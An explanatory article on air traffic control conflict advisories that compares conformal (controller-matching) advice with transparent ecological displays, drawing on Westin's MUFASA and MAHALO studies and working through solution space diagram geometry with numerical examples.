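# Transparency and ecological interface design as alternatives to conformal air traffic advisories

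## What conflict advisories are and why controllers turn them down

A conflict advisory is an instruction that software proposes to an air traffic controller for keeping two aircraft apart, such as a new heading for one of them. The controller can carry it out, alter it or refuse it. Developers in Europe and the United States have worked on such software for decades, largely hoping that the same number of controllers could handle more traffic. Controllers have often refused the advice or used the tools for something else. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) traces this history in detail. One remedy is to make the software solve conflicts as the individual controller would. Another is to keep the advice the same but change the display to show what it is based on.

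### The controller's task

An en-route controller handles aircraft in the middle part of a flight, between the airspace around one airport and the next. The controller watches one block of airspace, called a sector, on a radar display, guides each aircraft to the point where it leaves, and keeps it clear of the others. Regulators set the minimum distances between aircraft. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for controllers, requires 5 nautical miles horizontally in most en-route airspace and allows 3 under certain conditions. The vertical minimum is usually 1,000 feet. Above 29,000 feet, Airservices Australia's *separation standards* raise it to 2,000 feet, except where Reduced Vertical Separation Minima apply, as they do in much of the world's cruising airspace. Two aircraft lose separation only when they are closer than both the horizontal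 and vertical minimums at once, and even then they may be miles apart.

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer together than the required separation. To judge it, the controller has to estimate the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest each other, and how far apart they will be then. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an entry in an online reference on aviation safety, describes finding conflicts as arguably the most complex part of the job and solving them as fairly straightforward by comparison. To solve one, the controller picks a method, issues the instruction and checks that the aircraft complies. If that is right, a controller who has already spotted the conflict may feel little need for advice about it.

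When Westin wrote, controllers still did most of this work by eye and in their heads. More recent AI tools do not necessarily help with it. SMART, which the FAA launched in September 2026, combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers foresee congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). It is used to manage traffic flows, a step before anyone has to turn a particular aircraft.

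An advisory specifies which of the two aircraft should manoeuvre, whether it should change heading, speed or level, the direction and size of the change, and when to begin. It also implies a target closest point of approach (CPA), the separation that the manoeuvre should produce when the aircraft pass. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested machine-learning advisories on controllers, and the advisories differed from one another on nearly all of these points. A controller can therefore agree with most of an advisory but object to the choice of aircraft or the separation margin.

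### One conflict, several safe solutions

Suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, at the same level and both at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Each is 80 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. If nobody acts, they will both reach it in ten minutes.

The geometry of the remedy is simple if one ignores wind and treats turns as instantaneous. The aircraft are now 80√2, or about 113, miles apart, and seen from B, aircraft A is coming straight in. When one of two equally fast aircraft turns by an angle θ, the direction of their relative motion swings by half that angle. The distance at the CPA becomes

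CPA distance = √2 × d × sin(θ/2)

where d is each aircraft's distance from the crossing point. With d at 80 miles, a turn of about 5 degrees gives the required 5 miles, and a turn of 10 degrees gives almost 10. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* offers controllers a rule of thumb for the same case: at a right angle, the second aircraft must be 7.2 miles short of the crossing point when the first one gets there, because the gap will shrink by about 30% before the CPA.

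That leaves a good deal of choice.

| Solution | Smallest change that works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A turns right and passes behind B | About 5 degrees | A flies a little farther |
| B turns left and passes behind A | About 5 degrees | B flies a little farther |
| B turns right and passes ahead of A | About 5 degrees | Extra miles, and more watching |
| Both turn right | About 2.5 degrees each | Two instructions instead of one |
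| A slows down | About 40 knots | Slow to take effect, and needs watching |
| A climbs or descends | 1,000 feet | A leaves its planned level for a while |

In practice a controller would round these figures up to leave a margin. The necessary turn is about 10 degrees at 40 miles from the crossing point and about 20 degrees at 20 miles, so a controller who waits to see how things develop will need a bigger manoeuvre.

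None of the six solutions is wrong. Under international right-of-way rules, A would give way because B is on its right. Westin reports that controllers often ignore that rule and put one aircraft behind the other, because they can then forget about the pair. Other controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly and split the detour between them. Changing speed disturbs the flight plan least, as SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* points out, but the result is harder to see on the screen and changing winds can undo it. An algorithm could rank almost any of these first, depending on how its designers weigh miles flown, fuel and the size of the deviation, and a controller who gives more weight to workload will rank them differently.

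Real controllers do differ in this way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, gave fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, a right-angle conflict of this kind four times, hidden among other scenarios. Six consistently moved only one aircraft, but four of those chose one aircraft and two chose the other. Seven preferred a right turn, regardless of which aircraft they turned. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Any single solution a program offered would have gone against the habits of most of the group.

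Earlier tools ran into this difficulty both in the laboratory and outside it. The User Request Evaluation Tool, an American aid for detecting conflicts, often alerted controllers to conflicts they had already noticed, and they ended up using it to amend routes and replace their paper flight strips. Europe's Controller Resolution Assistant offered a ranked list of solutions based on strategies that controllers had described, but controllers in small trials still hesitated. Some doubted that the proposed manoeuvre would work, and many spent a long time searching the list for the solution they would have chosen anyway. Controllers in Lisbon tended to prefer turns, while those in Malmö tended to prefer changes of level. Westin also lists reasons unrelated to style for controllers giving up on such tools, including false alarms and inaccurate predictions.

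### Strategic conformance and its limits

Westin calls the missing fit strategic conformance, the degree to which the software's apparent problem-solving style matches that of the individual controller. The style is "apparent" because the controller sees only the proposed solution and has to guess at the reasoning. An advisory is conformal if it matches the controller's own way of solving the conflict and non-conformal if it does not, even if it is safe.

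The MUFASA project, part of a European programme to modernise air traffic management, tested whether controllers would favour advisories that matched their own solutions, without building software that could imitate a controller. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. About two weeks later they saw the same conflicts with the traffic rotated and the waypoints renamed, and what appeared to be an automated adviser proposed solutions. Half of its 512 advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers accepted 75.0% of the replays of their own solutions and 56.6% of the others. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions and responded to them about a second faster. They still rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (TU Delft's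 *MUFASA 2* page says 61). Westin calls the sixteen experienced, but they averaged 2.5 years in the job, and three were still in training.

The gap of 18 percentage points is substantial, and the experiment isolates it well because both kinds of advice were safe and came from human controllers. The 25% is harder to explain. Westin's later analysis suggests that controllers stick to a broad plan, such as which aircraft goes behind, but vary the direction and exact size of the turn, so a faithful replay may no longer match what the controller wants that day. A general dislike of machines looks like a weaker explanation, though the evidence comes from only five controllers and cannot settle the matter. When Westin told them that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation, they favoured the colleague in questionnaires but did not act on that preference in the simulator.

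If software could match a controller perfectly, it would save time and some mental effort. Westin thinks it could also help during a new tool's first months, when controllers have no experience on which to base trust. But software that only copied the controller could not offer a better solution than the controller already had, and it would repeat the controller's mistakes. The main reason to use computed advice is that a program can take into account information that a busy person cannot, such as traffic in a wider area or the effects of a turn further along the route. Advice that uses such information will sometimes look strange. Tailoring advice to individuals also causes trouble among colleagues, because controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, which is easier when everybody solves problems in roughly the same way.

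### Leaving the advice different and showing its basis

Westin, Hilburn and colleagues (2020) write in *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* that a system with information about the controller's preferences could explain why its solution departs from them and why it rates that solution higher. They wrote this at the start of MAHALO, a project that later varied conformance and transparency together in trials with controllers. Another alternative to conformal advisories is ecological interface design, a method of designing displays that show the limits on safe action so that operators can find and judge solutions for themselves.

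Transparency and explanation overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them. Transparency is how well the display lets the controller see the traffic situation and the basis of an advisory. An explanation adds pictures or text about why the software proposes a particular solution. In the example above, a display could shade every heading that would bring A within 5 miles of B. The controller could then see at a glance that a ten-degree turn is safe in either direction, but the shading would give no reason for choosing right over left. A line of text stating that the right turn takes A behind B with a target CPA of nearly 10 miles would come closer to a reason, and a comparison of the extra miles flown would come closer still.

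Controllers reject conflict advisories for at least two reasons. Some cannot tell quickly enough whether the advice will work, and a clear display of the constraints should help them. Others can see that it will work but prefer their own solution. The same display may not change their minds, and they may even see from it that their own solution is just as safe. They might accept the advice only if they had reason to think it was better, and sometimes there is no such reason.

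### Acceptance, agreement, understanding and trust

Acceptance is whether the controller accepts or rejects an advisory, while agreement is how far the controller says it is right. The two usually go together, but Westin found controllers who accepted advice they disagreed with and others who rejected advice they had rated well. Accepting takes one click, and a controller who mildly prefers another solution may not bother to enter it. A controller can also understand exactly why a program wants to turn aircraft A and still think it a poor idea, so Westin and colleagues measured acceptance, agreement and understanding separately in the MAHALO trials. Trust concerns the system more than any single advisory. It depends partly on the person's general attitude to automation and partly on how the system has performed so far, so a short simulator session is a poor guide to how trust will develop.

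Acceptance is the easiest of these to count, but also to misread. In MUFASA, controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, although the advice was no better in heavy traffic. The difference was about as large as the one that conformance made. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advisories, which did no harm in an experiment where every advisory was safe and the controllers had been told so.

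An operational system would give no such guarantee. Westin warns that users may accept a program that seems to think like them regardless of how good its solutions are. Westin and colleagues note in the Swedish study that well-designed explanations foster trust and acceptance but can also conceal the automation's errors. A display that raised acceptance of good and bad advisories alike would make the controller a worse safeguard. A useful display would help controllers accept unfamiliar advice when it is sound and catch it when it is not. An experiment can test whether a display helps controllers catch bad advice only if some of its advisories are wrong.

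## The theory of ecological interface design and what it predicts about acceptance

Ecological interface design comes from process control in plants such as nuclear power stations, where operators cannot see the process and depend on instruments. Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Illinois, developed it around 1990 to help experienced operators handle faults nobody had planned for. Other researchers later predicted that it would also help get people to accept a computer's advice, but this was not its original aim, and the prediction needs extra assumptions.

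### From gauges to constraints

Rasmussen and Vicente, in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argued that better training and displays will never eliminate human error, so a display should help people recover from their mistakes. The control rooms of the time made this difficult. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, objected to the usual practice of giving each sensor its own dial, which left operators to work out what the readings meant together. They compared it to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while watching fifteen meters, one for each coordinate of the laces, the arms and the shoe. Even a snapped lace would be hard to notice on those meters.

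Ecological interface design aims to give people instruments that measure what they need to know. Its model is the polar planimeter, a device that gives the area of any flat shape without the user measuring a length or knowing a formula. A controller needs to know whether two aircraft will pass safely, but a radar display shows only positions and speeds, so the controller has to work out the rest mentally. The word "ecological" refers to the psychologist James Gibson, who held that people directly see what their surroundings allow them to do, for example that a ledge is good for sitting on, without first estimating its height.

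In ecological interface design, the designer studies the work before studying the worker. The designer first lists the system's purposes and the available means of achieving them, then identifies the constraints, meaning the physical laws, equipment limits and rules that separate workable actions from unworkable ones. The designer then draws these constraints as shapes that can be read at a glance and, if possible, lets the operator act on the drawing directly, for example by dragging the line that represents an aircraft's heading. Interfaces designed this way have no standard look. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a post by one of the contributors to the method, illustrates this with four interfaces produced by the same process.

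Designers using older methods looked for the one best sequence of steps and built the display around it. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to be free to choose any strategy that served the system's goals, including one they chose because it suited them. This freedom is attractive in air traffic control because controllers differ in how they solve conflicts. But it also complicates using ecological interface design to persuade controllers to accept someone else's solution.

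### The levels of the separation problem

The analysis mainly uses Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For anything in the hierarchy, the level above shows why it is there and the level below shows how it is done. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen (2017), in *Designing for Situation Awareness*, describe a hierarchy for keeping aircraft apart. They developed it for pilots who might one day handle separation themselves, and later applied the same ideas to controllers. The right-hand column below applies it to the earlier example of aircraft A and B.

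| Level | In aircraft separation | For aircraft A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Safe, productive and efficient flight | They pass at least 5 miles apart without a long detour |
| Abstract function | Relative motion and separation | Seen from B, A is coming straight in |
| Generalised function | Coordinated manoeuvres | One aircraft turns, or both do |
| Physical function | The traffic and the means of steering it | The two aircraft and the instructions they can receive |
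| Physical form | Positions and states | Each is 80 miles from the crossing point at 480 knots |

The middle of the hierarchy took years to work out. In a power plant, the conservation of mass and energy connects the plant's purpose to its pipes and valves. The Delft group had no equivalent ready-made physics for keeping two aircraft apart, so they ran computer simulations of approaching aircraft until they settled on relative motion as the core of the problem.

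Conventional tools show the bottom of the hierarchy, such as positions and controls, and issue warnings about the top. The software handles the levels in between without showing them. According to Mulder and colleagues, this is why pilots testing such tools disagreed with the advice, distrusted it or relied on it too much. Hiding these levels also causes problems when controllers solve conflicts themselves. Mulder and colleagues cite an analysis in which close to half of all short-term conflict alerts resulted from the controller's response to an earlier alert.

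The method depends heavily on the designer's analysis. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that operators must trust the designer to have found the constraints that matter. They think analysis should determine what a display contains, and experiments should determine how to draw it. If the designer overlooks storms, a trial comparing two ways of drawing traffic in clear weather will not reveal the omission.

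### Skills, rules and knowledge

How to draw the constraints depends on how people will use them. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a controller moves the cursor to an aircraft's label while thinking about something else. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar situation triggers a stored rule. For example, when two aircraft converge at a right angle, the controller puts one behind the other because that has worked before. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits. If a thunderstorm closes half the sector while an aircraft with a failed engine needs to descend through the other half, the controller has to reason from how the aircraft will move and test a plan mentally before using it.

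A single instrument can serve all three. In Rasmussen's example, an operator may hold a flowmeter's needle at a set point, treat a wrong reading as a cue to recalibrate the meter, or suspect a leak if recalibration does not help. The danger is that people keep following rules in a situation that calls for reasoning. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated.

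Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design: theoretical foundations*, concluded that a display should support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. The main ecological display for controllers is the solution space diagram, which is drawn around a selected aircraft and shows the headings and speeds that would keep it clear of other traffic. No-go zones mark the headings and speeds that would lead to a loss of separation, and a controller can steer the aircraft out of them almost by eye. A zone across the aircraft's present course can also serve as a cue to act, and the controller can reason from its shape when several aircraft are involved.

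An advisory that only gives an instruction, such as turning aircraft A right by 10 degrees, encourages the controller to just click a button. Judging it properly requires working out the relative motion of A, B and other nearby traffic, and in one of Westin's experiments the controllers had 30 seconds to do this. If the display already shows the constraints, controllers can see much of what they would otherwise have to work out.

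### The traffic problem and the software's reasoning

A controller who sees that advisory might want to know whether the turn will work, or why the software chose it. Westin separated such questions using three criteria from Brown's work on tutoring software, and all three apply to the turn.

Domain transparency means that the display helps the controller understand the traffic itself. For this advisory, the diagram would show which of A's headings and speeds lead to within 5 miles of B, and the controller would see that the advised heading is not among them. An incomplete diagram can make sound advice look unsafe. Some earlier displays for pilots marked unsafe headings at the current speed and unsafe speeds on the current heading. The best solution was often a small change in both, which appeared inside the marked bands, so the computer seemed to be recommending a collision course. Mulder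 and colleagues report that this confused pilots and undermined their confidence in the advice.

Internal transparency concerns how the software arrives at its output. The controller would need to know, for instance, that the program projected both aircraft in straight lines, compared turning A with turning B, and ranked A's right turn first because it added the fewest miles. The controller does not need the full algorithm. Embedding transparency concerns the link between the screen, the user and the real world. If the controller accepts the advisory, A should receive the instruction and fly the turn shown, and the display should track the turn as it happens.

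As Westin notes, ecological interface design deals mainly with the domain. When he rated two versions of the solution space diagram, he scored the richer one clearly higher for its view of the traffic but only slightly higher for internal transparency. It made clearer how the program had calculated the no-go zones but gave no reason for the advice. His high-transparency condition therefore tests whether seeing the traffic better makes people accept unfamiliar solutions, a narrower question than whether understanding the software does.

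### Two predictions about acceptance

The argument for replacing conformance with transparency is that a display can give controllers the understanding they already feel they have of conformal advice. Conformal advice matches what they would have done, so they can fill in the reasons themselves. Westin suggests that it is in this sense already transparent, though the reasons a controller fills in may not be the program's. Non-conformal advice lacks this advantage, so the display has to help controllers understand it. A controller who understands what the system is doing can judge it more accurately and come to trust it where trust is deserved. That controller may then use a sound advisory even while preferring a different solution.

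If all this holds, conformance is only a substitute for understanding and should lose its value once the display provides that understanding. Westin predicted that conformal advisories would increase acceptance and agreement and speed up responses only when transparency was low. He also expected the more transparent display to raise acceptance of both conformal and nonconformal advisories.

The weak step in the argument is the last one, from understanding to acceptance. Understanding an advisory gives a controller better grounds for a decision, but the controller may still decide to reject it. In Westin's own diagram of the argument, understanding leads to attitudes, which lead to either "accept" or "reject".

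A rival prediction is that a clearer display helps controllers find what they dislike in the advice. A diagram of every safe heading shows the controller's own preferred solution, how close the advised course passes to other traffic, and whether a smaller turn would have been enough. Mulder and colleagues recommend the diagram partly because controllers can use it to check automated advice, and such a check is useful only if it can lead them to reject the advice. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) applied the method to this kind of checking in *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*, arguing that unreliable data still make human supervision necessary. In *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failure Diagnosis in Air Traffic Control* (2016), an added display feature helped people detect failed sensors, especially in complex traffic.

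Both predictions imply that controllers with a better display will reject more faulty advisories. They differ on advice that is sound but unfamiliar. Under the first, controllers should come to accept such advice nearly as often as conformal advice. Under the second, the gap in acceptance between the two should remain or widen. The MUFASA experiment found such a gap, but its results cannot show which prediction is right because all the controllers used the same display. That display included a simplified solution space diagram, so showing some of the constraints was not enough to close the gap.

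Both effects could also occur at once and cancel out. Suppose that controllers accept 57 of 100 non-conformal advisories on a poor display. With a better display, they might accept ten that they had rejected when they doubted the turn would work, and reject ten that they had accepted, because they could now see a solution they preferred. Acceptance would still be 57%, although the display had changed a fifth of the decisions. To detect this, an experimenter would have to ask controllers for their reasons as well as record which advisories they accepted.

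Research on other kinds of automation is inconclusive. Most of the studies in Westin's 2017 survey, which covers military robots, self-driving cars, recommendation systems and tools for airline dispatchers, found that transparency improved understanding. An influential model by Chen and colleagues divides transparency into what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. In two studies based on this model, inexperienced operators trusted a ground robot more when they received more of this information, and their workload did not increase. Helldin found that drivers who could see how well an automated car was performing took over faster when it failed, but her wider series of experiments also found longer decision times and heavier workload. Trust and acceptance did not always rise together. Users of one recommendation system accepted more suggestions when given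 explanations, although their trust did not increase. Pilots acting as dispatchers trusted a more transparent tool more but did not accept more of its advice. Nearly all the designers in these studies increased transparency by adding information, and Westin thinks some of the mixed results may come from adding too much or too little.

### Limits, clutter and the choice between safe options

People may work closer to the limit of safety when a display shows them where it is. Rasmussen described how activity drifts towards the boundary of safe performance, and in earlier trials of ecological cockpit displays some pilots flew considerably closer to the ground. Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, argues that the problem is showing only physical limits. Pilots should also see the required safety margins, just as drivers should know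 the speed limit as well as their car's top speed. Comans drew these margins separately from the terrain and tested the display in two experiments. In the first, sixteen commercial pilots escaping from low positions among high terrain stayed farther from the ground when they could see the margin. In the second, eight pilots and eight students had to avoid both terrain and traffic, and the added margins did not increase their clearance, although their flight paths varied less. Comans blames insufficient training and unsuitable scenarios, which is plausible, but only the first experiment clearly supports the argument.

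The objection is less serious for controllers, because the 5-mile minimum already includes a large safety margin. Still, a controller who turned A by only 5 degrees would leave no allowance for wind or a late turn. Early evidence suggests that the diagram has the opposite effect. In a study that Westin cites, experienced controllers chose more cautious solutions when they used it, although this added to the miles flown. Such controllers may well reject an advisory that passes close to a no-go zone, and the diagram makes those advisories easy to spot.

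The objection about clutter is harder to answer. Every nearby aircraft can add another zone, and Westin warns that too much information can slow visual search and even make people more confident in wrong judgements. Designers of ecological displays reply that the work is complicated, so an accurate display of it will be too. Mulder and colleagues call it a misconception that these displays are simple or quickly turn novices into experts. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, acknowledge that the method has raised usability concerns, and would rather judge a display by whether it supports productive thinking than by whether it deserves the label "ecological". That standard is sensible, but it doesn't specify when a designer should stop adding information. Westin says the method helps designers decide what to show but gives little guidance on how much.

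The most damaging objection to the argument about acceptance is that a diagram of the constraints gives no reason for choosing one safe option over another. Westin concedes that the transparency in his experiment did not cover this choice, and he looks for a remedy in research on recommendation systems. A "how" explanation might be that the software chose a turn because the controller usually solves such conflicts that way. A "why" explanation might be that the turn takes aircraft A closer to its destination, and a "trade-off" explanation might be that turning aircraft B would require a larger deviation. Controllers have little time to read, so he suggests showing these reasons in the diagram, perhaps by marking which constraints the software took into account.

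This would help when the reason lies in the traffic, such as a third aircraft that makes B's turn awkward later on. But the ranking often comes from weights the designers chose, which a drawing of the traffic will not show.

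## How a solution space diagram is computed and read

A solution space diagram is a map of velocities. The selected aircraft is at the centre, direction from the centre shows heading, and distance from the centre shows speed. Each point therefore represents an instruction the controller could give, such as heading 290 at 280 knots. A line from the centre shows the aircraft's present velocity, and shaded areas show no-go zones.

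The diagram's geometry comes from robotics, where Fiorini and Shiller described it in 1998 as "velocity obstacles". *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) notes that it was later adapted for aircraft. According to Westin, the diagram began as a display to help pilots avoid obstacles and later moved to the controller's screen. In March 2024, the Maastricht centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, gave its controllers LORD, a tool that draws on the Delft research (TU Delft, 2024). Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, trace LORD to velocity obstacles. The MAHALO project also used the diagram as input for machine learning.

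### From positions to a no-go zone

Suppose the controller selects aircraft A, and the only other traffic is aircraft B at the same level. The software calculates B's bearing and distance from A. It then treats B as stationary and uses A's velocity relative to B, which is A's velocity minus B's. This works because only the relative motion determines how close the two aircraft come.

Next, the software draws a circle around B with a radius equal to the 5-mile separation minimum. It then draws the two tangents from A, which are the lines that just touch this circle. If A's relative velocity points between the tangents, A will enter the circle and the aircraft will lose separation. Any other relative velocity is safe.

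A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so the line from A to B is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and the separation minimum is the side opposite A. The angle between the line to B and either tangent follows directly:

half-angle = arcsin(separation minimum / distance)

With a minimum separation of 5 miles, the half-angle is 7.2 degrees when B is 40 miles away, 14.5 degrees at 20 miles, 30 degrees at 10 miles and 90 degrees at 5 miles. Closer than that, no tangents exist because the aircraft have already lost separation. The same triangle gives the miss distance. If A's relative velocity points at an angle φ to one side of B, the distance at the CPA is the present distance times sin φ.

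The cone between the tangents contains relative velocities, but controllers give instructions in actual headings and speeds. The software therefore adds B's velocity to every point in the cone. This shifts the cone, without turning or stretching it, so that its tip is at the end of B's velocity line. Any actual velocity of A that falls inside the shifted cone leads to a loss of separation.

An aircraft can only fly within a certain range of speeds, so the software draws two circles around the centre, one for A's lowest speed and one for its highest. The part of the cone that lies in the ring between them is B's no-go zone. The software repeats this for every other aircraft nearby, and the unshaded part of the ring is A's solution space.

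The cone does not distinguish conflicts two minutes away from those an hour away, which rarely deserve attention. Designers either limit how far ahead the software checks for conflicts, generally to about five minutes according to Borst and colleagues, or use colour to show how soon a conflict would occur. In Westin's version, red marks velocities that would soon lead to a loss of separation, and orange marks those that leave more time.

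### A worked example

One of Westin's experiments used a conflict that is easy to calculate. Aircraft A flies west on heading 270 and aircraft B flies north on heading 360. Both fly at 260 knots, can fly anywhere between 200 and 320 knots, and will collide if nobody acts. Suppose they are now 20 miles apart, so that each is about 14 miles from the point where their paths cross.

B lies southwest of A, on a bearing of 225 degrees. The half-angle is arcsin(5/20), or 14.5 degrees, so the dangerous relative velocities point between about 210.5 and 239.5 degrees. A's relative velocity is 368 knots at 225 degrees, straight at B. The aircraft will be 5 miles apart in just under two and a half minutes.

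The software shifts the cone by B's velocity, which moves its tip due north to the 260-knot mark. At A's current speed, the shifted cone covers headings from about 241 to 299 degrees, so A must turn at least 29 degrees left to pass behind B or 29 degrees right to pass in front. This minimum turn is twice the cone's half-angle because the two aircraft fly at the same speed.

A cannot resolve this conflict by changing speed alone. On heading 270, it would have to slow to less than about 153 knots to cross behind B or exceed about 441 knots to cross ahead, and both speeds are well outside its range. On the diagram, the no-go zone therefore covers the full width of the ring at heading 270.

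Combining a change of speed with a turn works much better.

| A's new speed | No-go headings | Smallest left turn, behind B | Smallest right turn, ahead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 252 to 349 | 18 degrees | None |
| 260 knots | 241 to 299 | 29 degrees | 29 degrees |
| 320 knots | 235 to 284 | 35 degrees | 14 degrees |

Slowing down makes it easier for A to pass behind B, and speeding up makes it easier to pass in front. At 200 knots, A cannot cross ahead of B on any heading. The far edge of the no-go zone is at heading 349, a right turn of 79 degrees that puts A almost parallel to B and lets B overtake it.

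Additional aircraft can considerably change the available solutions. Suppose a third aircraft, C, is flying 8 miles south of A at the same speed and heading. At 260 knots, C rules out headings from 193 up to 270, so A can no longer turn left behind B. A 29-degree left turn would clear B but bring A within 5 miles of C in about a minute and a half. A controller who normally puts one aircraft behind the other would now have to turn A in front of B, or move B instead.

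A less obvious solution is for A to slow to 200 knots and turn left to heading 250, which would keep it more than 5 miles from both other aircraft. At 200 knots, C's zone disappears from the diagram because A falls behind C before getting close.

### Reading the traffic from the zones

A controller can also trace a zone back to the aircraft that caused it. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the information the diagram shows.

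The zone widens towards the intruder (the other aircraft). In the example, it widens towards the southwest, where B is on the radar screen. The zone does not line up exactly with B because its tip sits at the end of B's velocity line rather than at A.

A wider triangle means a closer intruder. B's triangle measures 29 degrees between its two sides at 20 miles and would measure 60 degrees at 10 miles.

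The tip of each triangle gives the intruder's velocity. The tip of B's triangle is 260 knots north of the diagram's centre, so B is flying north at 260 knots. If a tip lies near the end of A's own velocity line, that intruder is flying almost the same course and speed as A, as C is.

Reading the triangles takes practice. The hole in the middle of the ring removes part of many of them. Only a narrow strip of B's triangle remains along the inside of its northern edge, before it widens in the west. When the intruder is faster than A's top speed or slower than its lowest, the triangle's tip falls outside the ring, and the controller has to imagine where the two sides meet. The triangles also overlap in heavy traffic, so Borst and colleagues let the user click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

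### The triangle display and the heading band

Westin calls the complete ring, with its triangular zones, the triangle display. The heading band is a simpler version that keeps only a narrow strip at the aircraft's current speed. In the example with A and B, the band would be a thin circle around A, coloured between 241 and 299 and clear elsewhere.

Designers created the band so that the diagram would fit directly on the radar screen. The simplification is reasonable for en-route traffic, where controllers seldom change an aircraft's speed, partly because airliners at cruising altitude have little room to fly faster or slower. For a controller who intends to turn aircraft A without changing its speed, the band shows as much about the result as the triangle display would.

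The band hides most of what the triangles show about the traffic. A coloured arc has no tip or sides, so it cannot show B's speed, and a wide arc might come from a near aircraft or from a distant one on a similar course. Participants in an earlier experiment complained that the zones on the band were small, hard to tell apart and often overlapping. The band also hides combined solutions. The controller would have to scroll it down in steps of 10 knots, redrawing it six times, to discover that A can avoid both B and C at 200 knots, and would need a reason to try. The triangle display shows this gap from the start, though trainees in a later experiment rated that display as significantly more cluttered.

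This difference makes it harder to compare transparency with conformance. Westin recorded controllers' own solutions while they used the heading band and later replayed some of them on the triangle display. A turn that looked natural on the band may have looked clumsy once the speed options were visible. Westin concludes that a solution conformal on one display may not be conformal on another. A controller's measured style then depends partly on the display used to measure it, and an experiment that changes the display may also change conformance.

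### An advisory on the diagram

An advisory for one aircraft is a heading and a speed, so it is a single point on the triangle display. In Westin's simulator, the diagram opened automatically when an advisory arrived and showed the advisory inside it. The buttons for accepting and rejecting the advisory were in a separate window.

One advisory in that simulator proposed that the westbound aircraft turn right and speed up to 320 knots. Suppose the new heading is 290. On the triangle display, this point lies near the outer edge of the ring, just to the right of B's zone, so the controller can see that it is clear. A would pass about 6.3 miles from B at the CPA. But on a heading band drawn for 260 knots, heading 290 lies well inside the coloured arc, because at that speed the aircraft would pass only 3.5 miles apart. Unless the software redraws the band for the advised speed, the band is misleading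 in the same way as the earlier displays for pilots.

The safety margin of an advised point is hard to read on either display because the gap between the point and the edge of a zone is in degrees and knots, while the controller thinks in miles. Two points that look equally close to a zone can have very different margins. In the right-angle example, turning A 10 degrees further than necessary adds about 1.7 miles at the CPA when the aircraft are 20 miles apart, but almost 7 miles when they are 80 miles apart.

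A designer can solve this by drawing a second zone for the target CPA. If the software's target is 7 miles instead of 5, the half-angle in the example grows from 14.5 to 20.5 degrees, and the headings to avoid at 260 knots run from 229 to 311. The controller would then see the zone that the rules forbid within a wider zone that the software is set to avoid where possible. This would show why an advisory turned A by 41 degrees when 29 would have been legal.

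### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram covers only the horizontal plane. In Westin's simulation, nobody could change an aircraft's level. In real airspace, a climb or descent of 1,000 feet would often be the simplest way to resolve a conflict, but the diagram would not show this option to the controllers in Malmö who tended to prefer it.

The diagram also shows one aircraft's options assuming that all other aircraft continue as before. If A and B each turn 14.5 degrees to the right, they will pass 5 miles apart. On A's diagram, though, a 14.5-degree turn is in the middle of the no-go zone until B has turned. The display therefore gives little help to controllers who like to split the detour between two aircraft.

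The calculation projects each aircraft forward in a straight line at its present speed. Westin's version ignored wind, flight plans and uncertainty. If B is about to turn at a waypoint, the zone may mark a conflict that won't happen or miss one that will. The diagram also assumes that aircraft manoeuvre instantly, which matters near the edge of a zone. In the example, a 29-degree turn gives exactly 5 miles of separation, but only 4.2 if the pilot starts it 30 seconds late. The combined solution that avoids both B and C should leave 5.3 miles between A and B, but it leaves only 4.9 if A needs a minute to lose 60 knots. A sensible controller would stay away from the edge, and an algorithm should too, but the diagram shows the edge equally sharply whether the prediction is good or poor.

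Errors in the data are more dangerous because they can move the zone itself. Radar supplies an aircraft's position, ground speed and altitude, but the diagram also needs data such as the aircraft's direction of flight and speed limits. Borst and colleagues studied a version that got this information from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their own data. They cite field studies that found ADS-B positions up to 7.5 miles from the radar positions, mostly because a late message places an aircraft behind its true position.

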